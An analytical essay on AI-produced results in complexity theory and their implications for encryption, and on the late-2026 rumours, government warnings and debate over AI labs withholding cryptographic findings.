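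In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit. According to their hypothesis, there is some number greater than 1, perhaps 1.1 or 1.001, such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least that number to the power n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out less important factors, OpenAI's algorithm runs in time

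2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for any constant c greater than 1, such as 1.001, the algorithm takes less than c^n time on large enough inputs. It also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis.

Cook had already written about the refutation in October, and he published another post on the subject less than three hours after the essay. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler, 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own. The essay contrasts a new idea with "confirmation that an old idea is correct", and the October result was plainly a new idea. Cook could reply that the result didn't break any encryption either.

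Settling the conjecture didn't help anyone break encryption, because the new algorithm is faster only for enormous inputs. Suppose that the unknown constant in the exponent is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. With 2^64 variables, log n is 64 and log log n is 6, so the exponent is 6/8 of n, or 0.75n, compared with about 0.39n for the older methods. Under these assumptions, the new algorithm would need more than 2^500 variables to be faster, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms.

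Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the refutation paper's parameters to calculate when its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version with the best proven running time tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicted that a related method would never beat the techniques that practical programs already use for everyday 3-SAT problems.

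Even a much better 3-SAT algorithm might not help against AES. An attacker can translate the search for an AES key into 3-SAT, since anyone can quickly check a guessed key against a known message and its encryption. But the formula needs variables for the intermediate results of the encryption as well as for the 128 key bits. If it had 10,000 variables, an algorithm that cut the number of steps from 2^10000 to 2^5000 would still be far slower than trying all 2^128 keys. Fortnow similarly points out that translating subset sum or the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods.

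### New attacks on elliptic curves and lattices

Structured schemes did not escape so completely. By 29 October, researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Eike Kiltz, had used the refutation to derive a new classical algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, gives its expected running time on a curve over a b-bit prime field as

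2^(O(b / (log b)^(1/4))).

The best general methods had taken about 2^(b/2) steps on a b-bit curve. Cook asked what would happen if someone found radically better classical algorithms. The new method is one asymptotically, but it offers no advantage at practical sizes. If the unknown constant were 1, it would take about 2^152 steps on a 256-bit curve, compared with 2^128 for the old methods, and the two would be equal at 65,536 bits. With a constant of 2, they would be equal only on a curve whose points had coordinates 2^256 bits long.

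A team at Zhejiang University followed on 24 November with a version that doesn't use random choices, and social media posts claimed that elliptic-curve signatures had been broken. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, Kanno, chief technology officer of the Japanese company GMO Connect, read the paper in full and applied its procedure to P-256, a widely used curve. He found that a single step would take far more computation than the whole of the best older attack, and he saw no reason to change the estimate of about 128 bits of security for P-256. He added that neither his analysis nor the paper covers whether that step could be done faster another way.

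The refutation also led to the new classical attacks on structured lattices, which CIRG describes as "slightly subexponential-time". *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives one such attack. The byline credits ChatGPT, "with a lot of prompting from Nigel Paul Smart". The paper is, in its own words, "not a claim of a practical attack", and it gives no size at which the method would outperform the usual ones, because the thresholds are astronomical.

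The refutation may matter more to cryptographers as a warning about the kind of evidence they rely on. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note, written two years earlier, on why theorists believe that certain problems are hard. One such problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A clever method takes about n² steps, and theorists conjectured that no method could do substantially better. The note's only reasons for believing this were that many people had tried to find a faster method and that its author believed the conjecture too.

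Confidence in RSA and elliptic curves also rests mainly on failed attempts to break them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had survived for 27 years, and complexity theorists had built a large body of work on it. Its refutation shows that experts can be wrong to trust such a record, though Fortnow points out that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true. An algorithm that would take longer than the age of the universe to run can refute a conjecture, but it would be useless as a practical attack on RSA.

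### Faster matrix multiplication

In October 2026 OpenAI also published a faster way to multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n tables. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that OpenAI's method reaches 9/4, or 2.25, by "a completely different approach". In this case AI produced a new algorithm rather than confirming something researchers already believed.

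A general method with an exponent of 9/4 doesn't speed up factoring with the number field sieve, which ends by solving a huge system of equations. Almost every entry in the sieve's table is zero, and attackers already use methods that skip the zeros and have a running time that grows roughly as n². The general method would also need far more storage. For a number the size of RSA-250, the table has about 400 million rows. Its non-zero entries fit in well under a terabyte, but the full table, zeros included, would take up about 20,000 terabytes.

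Some attacks on ciphers and signature schemes lead to linear systems with few zero coefficients. If such a system had 2^60 equations, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 would reduce the work from about 2^142 to 2^135, assuming no hidden overhead. Careful designers already assume the lowest conceivable exponent, 2, when they estimate an attacker's work, so they don't need to change anything.

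OpenAI's October release also included a faster way to multiply large integers, which Aaronson says broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The old running time was proportional to n log n. The new method raises the log n factor to a power of about 0.9999999999999. For numbers a billion bits long, this would save less than a trillionth of the work, even if the two methods were otherwise equally efficient.

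The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that the release worried some of the world's leading cryptographers because of what AI might find as it keeps getting better at mathematics.

### Why VP and VNP leave encryption alone

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved another long-standing conjecture, that the classes VP and VNP are different. Aaronson (2026) explains it in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* by comparing two calculations on a table of numbers. For a table with the rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with many more products.

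The permanent is the determinant with its minus signs changed to plus signs. Schoolbook elimination computes the determinant of a large n-by-n table quickly, but it doesn't work for the permanent, and the best known method takes about 2^n operations. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of operations. VP is roughly the class of formulas that such methods can compute efficiently, and VNP is a class that contains both VP and the permanent.

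The proofs confirm Valiant's conjecture by showing that one calculation takes at least a certain amount of work, so they don't give an attacker any shortcut. They also offer defenders little reassurance. Anthropic's lower bound is exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω stands for an unspecified constant factor. With a constant of 1 and base 2 for both the exponential and the logarithm, the bound for a table with 1,024 rows would be about three million operations. That is roughly three times the number of entries, and far below the 2^128 operations that cryptographers want an attack to take at minimum.

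The theorem also doesn't apply to number systems in which adding any element to itself gives zero, because addition and subtraction are then the same and the permanent equals the determinant. AES builds its substitution table in such a system.

### What P versus NP would settle

Valiant's conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP are different, and that claim remains open. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in the claim from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and he raised it to 96 because of the new proofs. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of the results OpenAI released in October came closer to settling whether P and NP are different.

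If someone finds an algorithm that proves P equals NP and is fast in practice, Cook's division between mathematics and muddle would no longer matter. Such an algorithm could find any secret that an attacker can quickly recognise as correct, including an AES key, the prime factors of an RSA modulus, or an input that produces a given SHA-256 fingerprint. Only schemes that give an attacker no way to recognise the right answer would remain secure, such as the tag from two secret numbers in Anderson's textbook, provided that users never reuse their secrets.

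A proof that P equals NP might have no immediate effect on encryption. An algorithm that took n^20 steps to find an n-bit key would run in polynomial time, but against AES-128 it would need 128^20, or 2^140, steps, which is more than the 2^128 needed to try every key.

A proof that P and NP are different would do even less for real ciphers. It would show that some problems with easily checked answers are hard in the worst case, but a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every random key. Impagliazzo, who named Minicrypt, described a possible world in which P and NP are different but the hard cases almost never come up. Cryptography based on such problems would fail there. Factoring could also turn out to be easy even if P and NP are different.

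In 2022 Fortnow predicted a future called Optiland, in which people get most of the benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography. By November 2026 he thought the prediction about benefits was coming true. He asked what P = NP would let people do, "outside of breaking codes", that they couldn't already do by other means.

Fortnow, like Cook, expects AI to transform mathematics without necessarily breaking encryption. He still believes that settling P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't find by itself, but he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of his informal proofs, yet less than five years later it was finding the proofs itself.

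### Do attacks take more creativity than proofs?

Cook is right that confirming a belief doesn't break encryption, but it can take as much invention as finding an attack. OpenAI's October release included an AI proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had spent much of her career trying to prove the conjecture and never doubted it, though many of her colleagues did. She told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

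Some attacks need very little invention. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents read papers and propose large numbers of possible attacks, nearly all of which are wrong. Exact calculations eliminate the wrong ones, and a researcher judges the rest. The system found failures in eight published cryptographic constructions.

One of the eight was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The sender should be able to reveal only the message put inside, but this one could be opened to reveal any message. Another was a voting protocol that no longer let voters under pressure hide how they had voted. Olejnik and Naskrecki call many of the underlying mistakes "unglamorous", such as multiplication by zero.

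These were research designs that few people had studied, so they are much easier targets than RSA or ML-KEM. In every case, the flaw was in how the designers had used a hard problem, not in the problem itself. The AI found no attack on three other targets, though their guarantees were narrower than a reader might assume. The study shows that AI can find attacks by persistence, but not that persistence would be enough to find a fast factoring algorithm.

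The attack on HAWK is stronger evidence against Cook because HAWK was a serious candidate for standardisation, and Claude broke its security claims mostly by combining published methods. AI Frontiers considers breaking one algorithm much easier than showing that every relevant one is breakable, but gives AI "a real shot" at the harder task. Breaking public-key cryptography, as a lab is said to have done in Cook's rumour, would fall between these two tasks.

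### From what AI can do to what labs have

Cook's argument is strongest against the claim that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis must also be able to break RSA. Success on one hard problem doesn't guarantee success on another. According to Fortnow, OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given in October.

The argument is much less useful for judging whether a lab is keeping a result secret. A lab that had found a dangerous attack and kept it quiet would still publish its harmless proofs. Outsiders would see a long list of settled conjectures and no break of RSA, which is also what they would see if the lab had found nothing. The published record also lags behind what the labs can do, because they use models they haven't released.

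Judgements about AI's limits also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though it made progress on a related problem. Anyone who concluded then that the hypothesis was beyond AI would have been wrong within four months. Cook's essay was overtaken after only a week, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

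## Were the labs holding back cryptographic results?

The rumour that Cook discussed on 28 November began because cryptography was missing from the 372 problems on which OpenAI had published results on 6 October 2026. The release contained 722 manuscripts, and according to Aaronson, OpenAI published them on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. The technology commentator David Birch pointed out the absence of cryptography on 22 October. He had picked up the question from Aaronson's blog, along with a report that the big AI companies were discreetly testing whether their newest internal models could break important cryptographic protocols.

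Birch thought that a company with such a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and compared its position to Britain's in 1917. British codebreakers had read a telegram in which the German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain wanted the Americans to see it, but an open complaint would have prompted Germany to change its codes. Naval intelligence therefore leaked the text so that the Mexican telegraph company appeared to be the source.

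The gap was specific to OpenAI's release. Anthropic had published its attacks on HAWK and on shortened AES in July. Birch also mentions researchers at Meta who had spent several years training AI models to attack simplified versions of the problem behind ML-KEM.

### From "virtually certain" to RSA-2048

The rumour reached a much wider audience after Aaronson (2026) published the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* on 25 November. He mostly celebrated new OpenAI theorems about matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, but towards the end he wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources", that the AI labs were sitting on one or more cryptographic "bombshells". He immediately added that he was much less confident about what they were, because he had neither seen details nor heard directly from anyone at a lab. He worried that people had garbled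 the claims in passing them on.

Two days later, Aaronson (2026) published *Every call*, an imaginary telephone conversation with a financial newsletter. In it, he said he had specific information that the labs would soon release a major theoretical result, which would not endanger any system in use. He had also heard endless rumours of attacks that would be dangerous if real, but had no specific information about any such attack. He took the rumours seriously because earlier ones about the labs' mathematics had turned out to be right. He also thought it would be astonishing luck if every current protocol survived "superhuman AI mathematicians".

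People dropped this distinction as the story spread, which the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) traces in *Cryptopocalypse*. On Friday 27 November someone posted on social media that an AI company was rumoured to have cracked 2048-bit RSA, though Aaronson had never claimed that anyone had broken RSA. On Saturday the Guardian reported that experts believed the companies were withholding revelations that could cause "global chaos". That weekend Elon Musk replied to the RSA claim that he had "heard this from a few people".

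Cook published his essay that Saturday afternoon. About six and a half hours earlier, Basu and Sabin (2026) had quoted Aaronson's "virtually certain" in *AI's assault on the impossible*, an article for the news site Axios, and noted that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption. Cook mentions neither Aaronson nor the claim about 2048-bit RSA, and writes only that there is "speculation".

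Also that weekend, Anthropic's Stephen Weis shared a link to a page on the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) that was empty except for a notice that a statement had not yet appeared. In *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, Tangermann (2026) describes CIRG as 21 experts from institutions including MIT, Stanford and Johns Hopkins. The page encouraged the speculation because readers could tell that a serious group had something to announce, but not how bad it was.

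Many people knew about the results in advance. Recht reports that Anthropic employees had presented their lattice results at a conference at MIT on 16 November. Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono then recovered the title by using the AI models Gemini and Fable to guess plausible titles until the hash of one matched. This worked because there were few enough likely inputs to try, as with New York's taxi licences, and not because of a fault in the hash function. Hoskinson could have prevented it by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it, and revealing the string later.

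According to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) said on Monday 30 November that its cryptographers were "intensively" reviewing the rumour that someone had broken RSA-2048. The agency would give no assessment until they had finished. No lab had made the claim publicly, and outside experts doubted it. Tangermann's article appeared under a headline in which the agency "warns RSA may have been cracked", but the BSI had given no such warning. Its review was a response to the rumour and added no evidence for it.

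Anthropic published its lattice papers later that day. Aaronson confirmed that they contained the harmless result he had described. He still had no specific information about anything more dangerous, only rumours he couldn't trace.

### What silence can show

Cook links the word "evidence" in the essay to a post he wrote 15 years earlier. The post objects to the saying "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" because he thinks it confuses evidence with proof (Cook, 2011). We believe dodos are extinct because nobody has seen one for three centuries, which is strong evidence but not proof. But such evidence can mislead. Scientists thought the coelacanth, a fish then known only from fossils, had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938.

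Cook also explains how strong such evidence can be. If researchers examine N cases and find no examples, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/N. For example, if none of 1,000 tumours has a certain mutation, it probably occurs in fewer than 0.3 per cent of such tumours.

This "rule of three" works only if the search could have detected its target. Cook made this point to a reader who had brought up planets. The first planets astronomers discovered around other stars were all huge, but nobody concluded that small planets were rare, because the available methods couldn't detect them. Similarly, someone could read thousands of published papers without learning whether a lab was keeping an attack secret.

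People saw no cryptographic results from the labs and concluded that some were hidden, whereas we conclude that there are no dodos because nobody sees one. The inference about the labs can still be valid. In *Absence of Evidence*, Downey counts an observation as evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. By this definition, silence supports the rumour if labs with a dangerous result are more likely to publish nothing on cryptography than labs without one.

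Suppose a reader starts with a 20 per cent probability that some lab is hiding a dangerous cryptographic result, and that silence about cryptography is 95 per cent likely if a lab is hiding one and 50 per cent likely if none is. Out of 100 cases, 20 involve a hidden result, and the labs are silent in 19 of them. They are also silent in 40 of the other 80. A hidden result is therefore present in 19 of the 59 silent cases, so silence should raise the reader's estimate to about 32 per cent.

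These figures are invented. The table keeps the 95 per cent fixed and shows how the answer changes with the starting probability and the chance of silence when nothing is hidden.

| Starting probability | Silence 20% likely anyway | Silence 50% likely anyway | Silence 90% likely anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 9% | 5% |
| 20% | 54% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 83% | 66% | 51% |

The labs' silence about cryptography is almost no evidence that they are holding back results if labs with nothing to hide would usually be silent too.

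People also argued against the rumour by pointing out that no lab had announced a break of RSA. That argument is even weaker. If a lab with a dangerous attack had only a 5 per cent chance of announcing it, the lack of an announcement would lower a 20 per cent probability that a lab had such an attack to 19 per cent.

Anyone who finds silence suspicious should be reassured when it ends. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) gives a notorious example of someone breaking this rule. In 1942 the Californian politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Sabotage would surely have made him more suspicious too, so neither outcome could have reassured him.

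The calculation above avoids this fault but still gives a wrong answer. In the same 100 situations, the labs publish some cryptography 41 times, and only one of those involves a hidden result. A reader who used these figures on 30 November, when Anthropic published its lattice papers, would have put the probability of a hidden result at about 2 per cent. Recht took a similar view the next day, treating the papers as the whole of the "bombshell" and calling them "a total nothing result". Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they were withholding other findings.

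The assumed 95 per cent is wrong because a lab with a dangerous result has little reason to hold back harmless work as well. Anthropic, for example, published its lattice papers while keeping other findings secret. Whether a lab publishes any cryptography is therefore a poor guide to what it is hiding.

Aaronson's sources were better evidence than the silence. If a report from a well-informed person were ten times more likely when a lab really had a hidden result, it would raise the probability of one from 32 per cent to 83 per cent. A second report would count as much as the first only if it was independent. Many people had heard about the lattice work at or after the MIT meeting, and several reports from one presentation would count as little more than one. Such reports would also be about a quantum algorithm for lattices, so they would not support a story about RSA.

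### Other reasons for the gap

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the models found nothing worth publishing. Factoring may have no fast classical algorithm, in which case even a perfect mathematician would not find one. Labs seldom publish failed searches, though CIRG has asked them to.

A company that collected well-known open problems in mathematics could easily end up with few whose solutions would threaten a cipher. A famous conjecture is a precise statement that a model can try to prove or disprove, while cryptanalysis is more open-ended because a researcher has to choose a scheme, a type of attack and a standard for success.

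Checking an attack and warning the people affected also take time. Anthropic spent nearly a month checking its attack on shortened AES and gave HAWK's designers about a month's notice. At least two weeks passed between the first briefings on the lattice papers and their publication. A lab might also delay publishing all its cryptographic work until someone had judged which parts were dangerous. Outsiders would then see the same gap even if every paper turned out to be harmless.

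### The warnings of 2 December

Two days after the lattice papers, the US government issued two warnings that differed in tone. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the agency told organisations to inventory their public-key algorithms, modernise their key management systems, decide what to do about equipment they can't update, and move to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

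The NSA was calmer in a joint statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The agencies wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. But they also described a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information and asked industry to upgrade quickly.

These messages are compatible, because a replacement that takes years has to start well before the danger arrives. The NSA was also writing for the operators of the most sensitive systems, while the joint statement addressed everyone. Still, the joint statement's wording is less reassuring than it first appears, because a threat could be immediate for a few targets, or widespread but some years away, without being both "immediate and widespread".

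Some of the urgency came from existing deadlines. New purchases for US national security systems already had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Earlier in the year, an executive order had moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030, and Google had set itself a target of 2029.

The warning followed private disclosures by AI companies about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026). The Financial Times reported on 3 December that the companies were OpenAI and Anthropic. At first, outsiders could easily mistake the reason for the warnings. Otto's article of 2 December linked the NSA's push to Anthropic's lattice papers, which were an odd reason to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster because they had lowered confidence in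 both standards.

On the same day as the NSA's warning, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle called on organisations to speed up their migration. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was blunter than the government. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes his social media post: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Prince advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. He gave no details of the briefing, so we can't tell from his advice what the labs had found.

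### Confirmation from Britain

The clearest official confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who told the Financial Times that there had been a new and "valid" discovery. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, adds that the NCSC said the discovery concerned algorithms now in use, other than the lattice schemes. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat.

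His word "valid" carries weight because the NCSC employs cryptography experts and has no commercial interest in the labs' reputation. But the NCSC learned of the discovery from an NSA briefing, so the confirmation came from a close ally, not from independent researchers.

The NCSC also gave more measured advice than the NSA. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, wanted organisations to migrate faster if they had sensitive data, critical systems or complicated dependencies on other technology. For most users he recommended a "measured approach" and better general protection against cyberattacks.

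The Financial Times also reported that the labs' findings do not break RSA-2048, according to the news site Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). If that is right, the most specific version of the rumour the BSI was reviewing was false. But this is a press report about unpublished research, and the two companies did not mention RSA in their own statement.

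### The joint statement of 5 December

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the newspaper reports. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so they had existed all along. AI systems had also been finding programming mistakes in cryptographic software, but those can be fixed by correcting the software.

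The companies said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are not "an immediate threat to the public". They named no affected algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also did not say how much the weaknesses reduce security or whether both companies had found the same ones.

"Weaknesses" could refer to an attack that is faster than earlier methods but still infeasible, or to one that works in practice. The assurance about the public is consistent with either, because even a practical attack might pose no immediate threat while only a few trusted people knew the method.

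The companies' plans for their own systems give outsiders some further evidence. They brought the migration to post-quantum cryptography forward "from several years out to the first half of 2027", and critical systems will finish earlier. That is about three years ahead of the US government's deadline. A rushed migration costs money and can introduce mistakes, so companies would be unlikely to undertake one over a result of no practical importance. But they also know how quickly their models are improving, and may be preparing for what the next ones will find.

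The blogger Zvi (2026) surveyed the episode in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, published the same day. He concludes that our systems are less secure than we thought and will stay secure for less time. He also thinks the people who used the word "cracked" were wrong, and that much of the early talk came from misreading Aaronson.

### Cook's two statements about secrecy

Cook's essay raises two possibilities, which later events affect differently. It opens with speculation that AI labs are withholding cryptographic results "too dangerous to publish". This was largely correct. On 28 November Anthropic had still not published its lattice papers, though many experts had seen them. The companies date their other discoveries only to "recent months", but they almost certainly made them before the essay, since by 2 December the US government had been briefed and was ready to issue a warning.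 The companies' refusal to release their methods suggests they consider publication dangerous.

Near the end, Cook considers a stronger claim, that a big lab has found "a way to break public key cryptography" and is hiding it. He says "maybe" but gives a reason to think it "might not be the case". No public source establishes that anyone has a practical break of this kind. The companies acknowledge weaknesses, the British agency confirms a discovery, and the Financial Times denies that RSA-2048 has been broken, but these statements don't prove that no practical break exists.

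Aaronson's sources were right that the labs had unpublished results. People can easily take this as confirmation of the specific story about RSA, but it doesn't support that story, which others added later.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing an attack helps attackers immediately, while defenders may need years to replace the cryptography it affects. The two companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They reported the weaknesses they found to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

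Secrecy also protects messages that eavesdroppers have already recorded. If a method could decrypt those recordings, publishing it would expose them permanently, however quickly everyone switched to new encryption.

Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proposed a compromise before Anthropic and OpenAI made their announcement. In comments to Nature that Tangermann quotes, he argued that a company with a practical attack should disclose that the attack exists, keep the details secret and give the world a grace period to migrate. The companies broadly did this, though they have not described their findings as practical attacks or named the systems people should replace first.

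The announcement also answers part of Birch's worry about the Zimmermann telegram. Britain kept quiet because it wanted Germany to keep using a broken code. An agency that hoped to exploit the labs' findings would want everyone to keep their old cryptography, but the NSA publicly urged people to replace it. The NSA does have conflicting interests, because it both intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Before its warning, outsiders couldn't have told whether the silence was meant to protect users or to exploit them.

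### The case for openness

Outside researchers could verify the attack on HAWK's test version by running it, but they can't check the withheld findings, so the public has to trust two companies and the governments they briefed. If the findings were published, an outsider might find an error, a simpler attack or a reason why the method fails at realistic sizes. When Anthropic published its lattice papers, CIRG released an estimate of the computing resources the attack would need on the same day, and readers could see that the attack posed no practical danger.

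Recht goes further and argues that even the lattice papers needed no embargo. He writes that Anthropic could have posted them at once and "nothing would have happened". Instead it briefed a room full of people and let the rumours grow. Aaronson, who disagrees with Recht about the importance of the result, also couldn't see why Anthropic didn't release the paper once rumours were circulating.

They have a good case about those papers. The delay gave CIRG two weeks to prepare its analysis, which probably prevented some confusion on 30 November. But by the previous weekend the Guardian was reporting fears of "global chaos" and Musk had repeated the rumour about RSA. Publishing a few days early would have done little harm. Their case is much weaker for the findings announced on 5 December, because nobody outside the small group that has seen them can tell whether publication would be harmless.

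Selective briefings also leave people with unequal knowledge. Prince's company could plan its migration with information that its customers and smaller competitors lacked. Some people at the MIT meeting worked in cryptocurrency, where a rumour about broken signatures can move prices. Private briefings put their recipients in a difficult position too. When readers asked Aaronson what he knew, he refused to lie and gave them a partial answer. Hundreds of people abused him online for this, and one demanded that his university dismiss him.

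Withholding a result may not keep it secret for long. The companies warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". If Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness independently within a few months, a third group could soon find it too. Their announcement may also encourage others to look, since they now know there is something to find. DeBono used AI to recover a paper's title from its hash, a small example of how AI can exploit a limited clue.

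To justify testing their models this way, the companies cite Shafi Goldwasser, the MIT professor who called for more cryptography in response to AI. They summarise her as arguing that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a strong reason to let researchers keep looking for attacks, but it doesn't directly settle whether they should publish everything they find. The companies accept her point about research while keeping their own results secret.

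Her argument does apply to another part of their plan. Both companies are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards may stop criminals, but academics need the same help to test the systems everyone depends on. In the July comment that Willison quoted, Matthew Green welcomed AI as a new "public cryptanalysis capability" and hoped it would produce a stronger research literature and real confidence in the surviving schemes. Both will be harder to achieve if safeguards on the best models block independent cryptanalysts and the companies don't publish what their own researchers find.
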